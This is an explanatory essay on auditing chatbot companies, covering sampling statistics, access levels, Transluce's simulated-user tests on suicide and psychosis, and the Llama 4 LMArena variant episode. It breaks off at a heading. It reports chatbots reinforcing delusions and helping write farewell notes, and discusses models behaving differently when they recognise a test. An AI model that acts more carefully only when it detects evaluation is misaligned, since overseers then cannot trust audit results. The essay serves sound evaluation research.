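# Auditing AI companies when model outputs vary and most conversations are private

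## Why chatbot companies are hard to audit from outside

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company, someone assesses the company, or one of its models or products, against a stated criterion and reports the result. Accountants audit banks and inspectors audit organic farms in much the same way. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are a newer subject for audits, and much of the public interest in them concerns societal objectives, which are aims meant to benefit the public. For example, a chatbot should help a suicidal user rather than give instructions for suicide, and it should not manipulate people who confide in it.

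Chatbot companies are hard to audit from outside for two reasons. First, a chatbot's answers vary. The same prompt (the text a user sends) may get a safe reply once and a dangerous one the next time, so one transcript is poor evidence of how often either happens. Second, conversations are private. Almost nobody except the user and the company can read them, so an outside auditor does not know what people ask.

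### What an audit needs

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically of compliance with predefined standards. In practice, the auditor needs a standard to compare behaviour with and evidence of that behaviour. The auditor must also reach a verdict independently of the company, and the findings must reach people who can act on them.

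A company can suppress or control the findings of people it employs or hires to examine its products. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. It also cites HireVue, a hiring software company that hired a consultancy to audit its product and then controlled the release of the results. By convention, a first-party audit is done by the company itself, a second-party audit by a contractual partner, and a third-party audit by an ostensibly independent body applying set standards. Academics, journalists and non-profit groups who test a product uninvited fall outside these categories, though Raji and colleagues credit such outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm. These outsiders are also auditors in a wider sense, because they test a product against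 a stated criterion and publish what they find.

The auditor must also decide what to examine. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes governance audits, which examine how a company works, from model audits and application audits, which examine performance. For a chatbot company, these cover the company, the model and the product respectively. The model is the trained network, and the product that people use combines it with instructions, filters and stored memories. A filter may catch a crisis prompt that the model handles badly in laboratory tests, while the product's instructions may make a well-behaved model behave worse. An audit of the company would cover matters that no prompt can reveal, such as who reads the filter's alerts and how quickly that person can change the product.

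### From a public aim to a criterion

Auditors can't count breaches of an aim like "protect users in crisis" until someone decides which messages signal a crisis, which replies to them are unacceptable, and how many unacceptable replies are too many. Suppose a user writes that he has lost his job and asks how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous. One auditor might require replies to name a crisis line, while another might forbid them to state the dose. Both rules are reasonable readings of the aim, but a reply that names the crisis line and states the dose would pass the first and fail the second.

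A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, shows why this choice matters. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recount it in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. ProPublica, a news organisation, found racial disparities in false positives, the cases in which the tool wrongly predicts a new crime, and called the outcome discriminatory against Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, so a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The data supported both claims. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite mathematical results showing that some definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied together. Where definitions conflict in this way, more evidence will not settle the argument, and somebody has to choose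 between them.

A legislature or regulator can choose the standard for an audit. Under the four-fifths rule in American hiring, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group counts as a warning sign of discrimination. An auditor can check this with simple arithmetic. Chatbot safety has few standards this precise, and Vadlamani and colleagues complain that much safety research proceeds as if "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

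Auditors can also hold a company to its own published rules, such as its usage policy or its description of good model behaviour, which it can hardly call unfair. But the company can loosen these rules later, and the audit will not cover anything they omit. Outside bodies may set the standard instead, as when clinicians write down how a professional should respond to a suicidal patient. Such a standard is independent of the company, but the company can reject it or use only the parts that make it look good. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm, advertised 100% accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while the lawsuits against the firm were about how it had obtained its images of faces.

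### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The reply is therefore stochastic, meaning that it depends partly on chance. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, but small rounding differences on parallel hardware can still change the reply.

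In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured the effect on refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each request was sent 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels on different runs. At temperature 0 the label still changed for 5% to 12% of them, though some of that was noise from the judging model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of inconsistent requests was 32% with one judge and 27% with another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which used 100 samples for each configuration, also found failures at temperature 0, at a rate of about 5.5%.

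Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the percentages do not carry over. The inconsistency was worst where the harm is debatable, with 89% of requests for copyrighted material falling below Larsen's threshold for stability, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The self-harm result is mildly reassuring about suicidal users, but 15 blunt requests are weak evidence about how models respond to people who may only hint at what they mean. Larsen also found, in an exploratory analysis, that prompts of several sentences were less stable than short ones.

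One reply to a prompt is weak evidence of how a model usually answers that prompt, and a screenshot of a terrible answer proves only that the answer is possible. An average over many prompts is more reliable. Collecting one reply to each of 1,000 different prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate (the share of answers to a given kind of prompt that breach the criterion). This estimate is usually more precise than one based on 100 replies to each of ten prompts.

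Repeating a test can average out chance, but not variation caused by differences in the system being tested. Companies place hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's message, and changing these instructions can change how the same model behaves. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the "system prompts in force" among the records available to whoever runs the deployment, but an outsider who only sends messages does not have them. Some products store facts about the user and draw on them in later conversations, so an auditor with a new account may get a different answer than someone who has confided in the chatbot for months. A company can also update a model or a filter without announcing it, so a test from March may not describe the product in April. Some services automatically route each message to one of several models, and the auditor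 may not learn which one answered. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that, because of changes like these, audits should run continuously after release. An audit result needs at least a date and a description of the account used.

### Private chats and public posts

Social media companies also run complicated and changing systems, but outsiders can see much of their output. Researchers can collect public posts, count how many break a rule and track how widely they spread. They can check a company's claims in the same way. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that ProPublica's reporters repeatedly found discriminatory advertisements on Facebook after the company claimed to have removed them.

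Most chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders cannot browse them, or search them for mentions of suicide and read the replies. While the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Kapoor and Narayanan listed questions about real-world use and answered each with "We don't know". How many people had used a chatbot to diagnose themselves, or for legal or financial advice, and how often was the answer wrong? How often had AI search engines defamed someone? How often did users meet racial, gender or political bias? How many people were trying to generate disinformation or child abuse images, and how often did they get past the filters? These questions are all about how often something happens in real use, which laboratory tests do not measure.

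Some conversations do become public, usually because something went wrong or because a user found the answer funny or shocking enough to post. These transcripts can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but counting them doesn't show how often it happens. Reports of suspected drug side effects have the same limitation, because doctors and patients submit them voluntarily and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance therefore tells companies not to use these reports to work out how common a side effect is.

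### The deployed rate

What the public has most reason to care about is the deployed rate, the share of all real conversations that breach the criterion. It depends on how often people send each type of prompt and on how often the chatbot fails when they do:

deployed rate = Σₓ P(x) × P(breach | x)

The sum runs over all prompt types x. P(x) is the prevalence of a type, its share of real use, and P(breach | x) is the failure rate on that type. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, applies the same calculation to individual queries. Each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The deployed rate is the average of these probabilities over the distribution of queries in real use.

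Because a chatbot's answers vary, an auditor has to collect and grade many replies to estimate how often it fails on risky prompts. The auditor also cannot see how often users send such prompts, since most conversations are private. Suppose that risky prompts make up 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic, and that the chatbot fails on 2% of them and never on anything else. Its failure rate in deployment is then 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000 conversations. If risky prompts make up 0.5% of traffic instead, the rate is 1 in 10,000, but the auditor's tests would give the same results because they measure only the 2%.

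Auditors who don't know how often a situation arises in real use can also get a comparison between products backwards. Suppose users are in crisis in 2% of a companion app's conversations and 0.1% of a coding assistant's. If the app mishandles 1% of those conversations and the assistant mishandles 2%, the app looks safer in a test. In use, however, the app mishandles a crisis in 1 of every 5,000 conversations, compared with 1 in 50,000 for the assistant.

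The same problem arises within a single test. Risky prompts include open statements of intent, indirect hints, questions about a friend and much else, and a chatbot may handle some of these far better than others. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the auditor includes, and an auditor who hasn't seen real traffic has to guess how common each kind is.

### How many tests a low rate takes

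If an auditor runs n independent tests and finds no breach, they can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug companies use the rule when no one in a trial has a particular side effect.

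An auditor needs relatively few prompts to bound the rate of a common failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough for a harm rate of 1%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that test. Rare failures require far more prompts. Bounding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, using prompts that mirror ordinary traffic, and a person or a program has to grade every response. Even at that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 10,000 breaches.

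It is thus easy to read too much into the results of ordinary-sized tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically show no failure at all, "but zero is not a rate". Kaur compares how much a clean run of 520 prompts and a single observed harm each help to determine whether a model's harm rate is at a feared level or half of it. If the feared level is 1%, the clean run is stronger evidence. If it is 1 in 100,000, a single harmful reply provides more than 250 times as much information, because a clean run is almost certain at either rate.

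Researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of rare failures with fewer queries. The ALE method manipulates the scores that a model gives to tokens so that a rare failure becomes common, measures how often it happens, and uses the result to estimate the original rate. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the misuse risk among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But ALE needs the token scores, and most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues used token probabilities, which an outsider with only a chat window generally can't see. Their forecasts also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, which an outsider generally doesn't know.

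Knowing how common risky prompts are would save far more work. If every breach comes from risky prompts, and these are 0.1% of traffic, a deployed breach rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a failure rate of 1% on risky prompts. An auditor can bound the rate at that level with about 300 clean trials on risky prompts, a thousandth of the number that ordinary traffic would require. If risky prompts are 0.5% of traffic, the matching failure rate is 0.2% and the auditor needs about 1,500 trials. A company can estimate the share from its conversation logs, but an outsider has to assume it is 0.5% or higher and run at least that many trials.

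The saving holds only if the test prompts resemble the risky prompts that people really send, which Kaur calls distributional validity. The logs are the best guide to that too. The trials must also be close to independent. If fifty rewordings of one message tend to succeed or fail together, an auditor who counts them as fifty trials will claim a tighter bound than the evidence supports.

### Levels of access

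How much an auditor can learn depends on what access the company gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to the model (black-box, grey-box and white-box) and adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers everything around the model. The table follows these definitions and adds how much each type of access helps an auditor measure the two halves of the deployed rate.

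| Access | What the auditor gets | Failure rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends prompts and reads replies | Direct measurement, at the price of many trials | Nothing |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) | Better-aimed attacks, and some extrapolation to rare failures | Nothing |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Strongest search for failures, and inspection of their causes | Nothing |
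| Documents and staff | Methods, data, deployment details, internal test results, help from developers | Tests aimed at known weak spots | Possible, if the company includes logs or usage counts |

Papers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box access" to mean access to the records of a running service, including its logs and system prompts, but not to the model's weights. An auditor with that access could count risky prompts, but one with grey-box access as Casper and colleagues define it could not. If a report says only that an audit was "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the auditor could count risky prompts, which is the most important point.

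Casper and colleagues criticize black-box access, which was, as far as the public knew when they wrote, the main way outside auditors examined the leading AI systems. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so testers rely on hunches about which prompts matter and miss failures that need an unusual trigger. Testers also cannot examine an input filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. When a tester asks a model to explain a bad answer, the explanation often does not match the process that produced the answer.

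White-box access removes some of these limits. Auditors can use gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output, to search for failures by calculation instead of guesswork. They can also retrain the model to reveal dangerous abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. To show that a model is not sycophantic, a black-box tester can only collect conversations in which it did not pander. If an auditor with white-box access found that the model's internal state did not represent whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence that the model cannot tailor its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are still imperfect. They argue that companies can guard against auditors leaking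 trade secrets by keeping the weights on company servers, hosting auditors on site, and binding them by contract, as financial auditors are bound.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box testing more credit. It treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have and the most flexible form of access, because the evidence clearly comes from the system itself, while evidence from other forms of access is less conclusive. The paper accepts that black-box tests are not always enough, since they reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes black-box access with minimal information for a minor update and grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability. Experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.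 But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggest that the value of deeper access varies by task.

The argument of Casper and colleagues is strongest for worst cases, where an auditor wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. For a societal objective such as protecting users in crisis, auditors also need a count of real conversations, because a model's weights do not record who is talking to it this week. An auditor with access to every parameter could still be unable to tell whether a problem occurs in 1 in 50,000 real conversations or 1 in 10,000. Outsiders could get this count most easily if the company published it.

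### The call for transparency reports

Kapoor and Narayanan wanted chatbot companies to publish regular reports on harmful output, as social media companies already do for harmful content under pressure from the public and regulators. A company would define each category of harmful output, explain how it detects that category, state how often it occurred during the period, describe the safeguards against it, and analyze how well they work. Where the harm came from users breaking the terms of service, the company would also have to account for its enforcement. The duty would fall most heavily on general-purpose chatbots and on products for high-risk settings such as medicine, finance, law and hiring. People can run openly released models on their own machines, where nobody can count the harmful outputs, so for those models Kapoor and Narayanan would place the duty on the cloud services that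 host them.

Kapoor and Narayanan expected companies to resist because they would have to pay medical and legal experts to judge answers, would risk embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, and might regard data on how people use chatbots as a commercial secret. The two thought the expense was justified, and they responded to the worry about embarrassment by saying that the whole purpose was to let the public see how well companies were doing. They wrote that lawmakers should compel companies to publish if they would not do so voluntarily. They also noted that none of the dozen or so transparency measures for large models in the draft AI Act dealt with usage.

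Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a company need not read every conversation, because it can estimate a frequency from a small sample. That is right for prevalence. If risky prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 20% either way. The same sample is too small for rare breaches, since it will contain only about two if they occur in 1 in 50,000 deployed conversations. They also suggested that software first pick out the conversations on a sensitive topic and people judge only those. This helps, but the count then depends on what the software recognises. If it misses a cry for help, no human reviewer sees it, and the company will not know how many such conversations were missed unless people also read a random sample of those the software did not select.

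## Transluce's simulated-user tests on suicide, psychosis and mania

Outsiders who cannot read real conversations with a chatbot can stage their own and measure how it handles them. Transluce, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, did this for users in a mental health crisis, on what it calls the largest scale of any independent evaluation so far. In August 2026, it reported results from more than 50,000 staged conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) and mania (abnormally high energy and confidence). Transluce tested 77 variants of models that eight companies had released between May 2024 and July 2026.

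### How Transluce staged and graded the conversations

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a particular person in conversation with the model under test. Transluce created 157 of them and deliberately made many of them difficult edge cases. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes examples of such instructions from SIM-VAIL, a similar but smaller test. In one, a lonely user with depression gradually tries to make the chatbot their main emotional support. In another, a user with psychosis suspects that someone is watching them or sending them signals.

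The simulated user opens the conversation and then responds to each of the chatbot's answers. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, or roughly ten from each side. The length matters because people may reveal their distress gradually, and because each answer affects what the user writes next, which a fixed list of questions cannot reproduce. For example, if a chatbot goes along with a mildly odd belief early on, the user may bring it a much stranger one later.

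Language models called automated judges, or model graders, then read each conversation and decide whether it shows behaviours described in a written rubric. The judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, a crisis support service. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others are less clear-cut, and Transluce added them as it came across them during the work. One example is helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

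Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users against labels from people, automated diagnostics, and anonymised data about real use from OpenAI and Anthropic. When people label conversations that a judge has scored, the auditor can count the failures the judge missed and the acceptable conversations it flagged. The auditor needs both counts for each behaviour, because a judge that reliably detects instructions for suicide may still be poor at detecting subtle encouragement of a delusion.

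### Results for older and newer models

The newest models did much better than their predecessors with simulated users in obvious crisis. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model. The newer models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in Transluce's tests, and they helped users reach human support more often.

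Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* gave the figure of up to 82% for older models but named only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, leaving out Anthropic's Opus 4. It also reported that Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusional thinking more often and rarely directing users to human help.

Transluce could test the older models only through the API, the interface that software developers use, because the companies no longer offered them in their consumer apps. An app may add its own instructions and filters, so 82% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o, or any other older model, reinforced delusions in app users.

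The remaining failures mostly occur when a user presents the situation as a practical task. Recent models will still help with a story about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user, and they sometimes help write farewell notes to loved ones. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots Are Getting Better at Identifying Suicide Risk* (2026), helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot may urge the user to seek support and then supply the note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply such material without expressing concern, but an auditor who checked only whether a reply named a hotline would miss the harmful part.

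It is harder to say how a chatbot should respond to requests for fiction about suicide. A model that refused them all would score perfectly on this behaviour but fail many users who were in no danger, such as novelists. To detect unnecessary refusals, an auditor also needs conversations with users who are not in crisis. SIM-VAIL includes control users who can serve as this baseline.

Results from other simulated-user tests are broadly consistent with Transluce's findings on delusions. SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* that concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*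 also found that risk built up over a conversation and was lower in newer models. All these tests rely on simulated users, so any systematic difference between simulated and real users could affect all their results.

### Why repeated answers are not independent evidence

Before Transluce, the best-known test of chatbots on suicide used fixed questions. Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, collecting 9,000 answers in total. Thirteen clinical experts sorted the questions into five levels of risk. The researchers then recorded whether each answer addressed the question directly or avoided it, for example by declining or referring the user to a hotline.

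ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and neither they nor Gemini directly answered any very-high-risk question. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels that clinicians had set. Claude was more likely than ChatGPT to answer directly, and Gemini was much less likely. A direct answer is not always a failure. Someone asking for suicide statistics should probably get them, so Gemini's caution had a drawback as well as a benefit.

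Each chatbot gave 3,000 answers, but they concerned only 30 questions. If a chatbot has refused a question 60 times in a row, its 61st refusal reveals almost nothing new about how it treats other questions. Statisticians express this loss of information as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of times the auditor runs each prompt, and r is the correlation between results on the same prompt. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent answers, each to a different prompt, that would estimate the average failure rate equally well.

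The formula follows from the variance of an average. If a single result has variance σ², the average of m results on one prompt has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. When r is 0, this is σ²/m, so every repeat counts in full. The variance stays at σ² however many repeats are run when r is 1, because a prompt that fails once always fails. The correlation r is high when some prompts cause far more failures than others. For instance, it is about 0.5 if half of the prompts fail 15% of the time and the other half fail 85% of the time.

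With 100 repeats and r = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so 3,000 answers to 30 prompts are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by r, which is 60. The value 0.5 is only illustrative. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation and with how an auditor divides 3,000 answers among prompts.

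| Prompts × repeats | Effective sample if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 100 | 275 | 59 | 33 |
| 300 × 10 | 1,579 | 545 | 330 |
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

This matters most when a test finds no failures. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent answers without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the 3,000 answers are only as informative as 59 independent ones, the limit is about 5%. An auditor also cannot estimate r from a test without failures, because every result is the same, and so has to assume a value or take one from a test that did produce failures.

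The design effect also helps to interpret the RAND result on intermediate risk. RAND used thirty questions across five risk levels, an average of six per level. With so few, a real difference between low-risk and medium-risk questions, for example, would be hard to detect even if each question were asked another thousand times.

Transluce's 50,000 conversations also amount to fewer independent ones. If Transluce had spread them evenly, each of the 77 variants would have had about 650 conversations, or roughly four with each simulated user. At r = 0.5, those 650 would provide about as much information as 250 independent conversations. That is easily enough to distinguish an 80% failure rate from a 20% one, but a variant with no failures in the test could still have a failure rate of about 1% with similar users.

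A test with more distinct conversations can do better on this count. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a public test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations and that OpenAI generated four replies per model. If that means four replies to each conversation, each model's 4,860 replies are worth about 1,940 independent ones at r = 0.5. But Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results, so the scores are not an independent clinical validation.

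Repeated runs can show that a chatbot which usually answers a prompt safely fails on it one time in twenty. Running every model with the same simulated users also makes comparisons between models more precise, because a difficult user is difficult for all of them and much of the variation between users cancels out. Transluce notes that this comparison is impossible in real use, where no two users have the same conversation. Its evidence that newer models improved is therefore stronger than its evidence about any one model's exact failure rate.

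The problem is worst in a test with only one simulated user. Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York and colleagues created a character called Lee, who came to believe the world was a computer simulation, and tested five models with messages from him. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* reports that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a high-risk, low-safety profile. The study shows how the models responded to Lee, but even many more messages from him would provide little evidence of how they respond to someone with a different delusion.

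### What the companies contributed

One objection to simulated users is that a language model may portray a suicidal person inaccurately. The simulated user may state its distress too clearly, write too neatly, or accept advice that a real person would ignore. Chatbots would then look safer than they are, because the test would leave out the hardest cases.

To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce relied mainly on information about real users from the companies. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce also published MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Google instead gave Transluce special access to study how the API differs from the consumer app, which OpenAI and Anthropic also did.

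The patterns are better than guesswork, but they come from users of only two products, and people who confide in Gemini or DeepSeek may write differently. Transluce also could not read the underlying chats to see what the patterns left out. If the companies' software missed people who only hint at suicide, for example, the simulated users would probably lack those hints too.

Real conversations can also be much longer than simulated ones. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. A 20-message conversation cannot show how a chatbot behaves after a user has confided in it for months. To study this, Nicholls and colleagues tested each model with different amounts of earlier conversation with Lee, from none to a long series of chats.

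Researchers can also avoid simulated users. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test called DelusionEval from real transcripts of people who reported psychological harm. However, the model under test has to continue a conversation that a different chatbot helped to shape, and the person cannot react to its answer.

Three of the companies under test helped with the study, which also raises a question about its independence. They did not write the rubrics or grade the answers, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to extract from their chats. Transluce depended on their goodwill for data that no law required them to share in this form, which gave it a reason to avoid offending them. Transluce also has other ties to developers. It said in a fundraising appeal that developers had used its systems to align models such as Claude 4, and it later took on work inside OpenAI.

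Transluce made it easier for others to check for bias by publishing a template of its legal agreements with the three companies and a disclosure of the conditions under which it worked, following a standard called AEF-1. Some of its results were unflattering to the companies that helped. For example, Opus 4, a member of the Claude 4 family, was among the models that reinforced delusions most often.

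AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out what independence should require of evaluators who work inside companies. They should keep full editorial control, and the companies they evaluate should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. These conditions are also a sensible standard for judging Transluce's evaluation, which the letter cites as an early use of AEF-1. But three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter, so it is not an independent judgment of Transluce.

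Because Transluce released its simulated users' profiles and rubrics along with the transcripts, a developer could now train a model to do well on exactly those cases. Later scores on the same 157 users will therefore be weaker evidence than the first ones. A future auditor could keep some profiles secret, but that part of the test would then be harder for others to check.

### Errors by the graders

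Having people read 50,000 conversations carefully would be too expensive, so the results depend on automated judges. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable conversations. If a model fails 75% of the time, the measured rate will be 68%, which is close enough for most purposes. If a model fails 1% of the time, the measured rate will be 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged conversations will be false alarms.

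Errors of this size could not explain the drop in reinforced delusions from 69–82% to 2–36%, but they could reverse the order of two models that fail 1% and 2% of the time, especially if the judge makes more mistakes with one model's style of writing. The judge found almost no encouragement of suicide in newer models, so it raised few false alarms there, but it may have missed replies that encourage suicide subtly. People can check for this only by reading a sample of the conversations that the judge passed.

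Even the human labels are uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that developers rely on human experts to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe, but the experts rarely agree. When clinicians disagree, an automated judge has no single right answer to match, and high average agreement may hide disagreement on the hardest cases.

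Transluce reduced this problem by asking about specific behaviours. Two clinicians may disagree on whether a reply was safe but still agree that the reply helped write a farewell note. However, readers must decide for themselves how bad each behaviour is, particularly for the half of the listed behaviours whose effect on people in crisis is not well established. Transluce released the transcripts and more than a million judging results, so anyone who rejects a rubric can write another and use it to grade the same conversations again.

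### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it may change the model's behaviour. Needham and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people. A model might recognise a simulated user by unnaturally tidy writing or by messages that all advance the scenario.

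If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. This could explain part of the improvement between generations, since newer models may be better at detecting tests. The measured rate could also be too high, because a model that takes a simulated user for a role-play character might treat the danger as fictional and be more willing to help with a farewell note.

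Transluce still found failures, so any awareness of being tested did not make the models behave perfectly, but the failures don't show how much it affected their behavior. An auditor can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare failure rates with and without them, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it. It would be more informative to replace some simulated messages with real ones and check whether the results change. Most directly, a company could apply Transluce's rubrics to real conversations in its logs.

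### From a simulated failure rate to real use

Even if the simulated users were realistic, the judges were accurate and the models could not detect the test, Transluce's results would show how often models fail in its tests, not how often they fail in deployment. The failure rates are probably also higher than they would be for a typical group of users in crisis, because Transluce included so many difficult cases.

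The mix of cases in other tests is no closer to real use. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined 332 mental health conversations from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of the 332, suicidal crisis 4.5% (about 15 conversations) and psychosis 0.9% (about three). A model could handle all three psychosis conversations badly with little effect on its average score. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the conversations in MentalHealthBench, and OpenAI warns that the mix of topics does not reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI.

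An auditor who knew the real mix of conversations could reweight the results to match it, but published company figures are too coarse. NPR cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That estimate counts users, not conversations, and doesn't cover delusions or people who only hint at suicide. Multiplying it by one of Transluce's percentages therefore would not give the share of real conversations that go wrong.

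## Tests of whether the public is served the model that was audited

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that once the official version became available, users quickly noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on LMArena.

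Meta entered a variant tuned for conversation, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on LMArena. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta labelled this one correctly. However, Meta did not mention that the results did not apply to the model people could download.

LMArena's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the ranking and updated their policies. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The Decoder (2025) reported that the variant's answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Neowin reported that the released version later ranked below months-old rivals.

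The votes measured the popularity of the Llama variant, not of the model people could download. A safety audit has the same weakness, because the company may later alter the system or replace the model with a cheaper one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached people using xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Users spotted the Llama variant by its style, but a small rise in dangerous replies would be much harder to notice.

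### Comparing samples of replies

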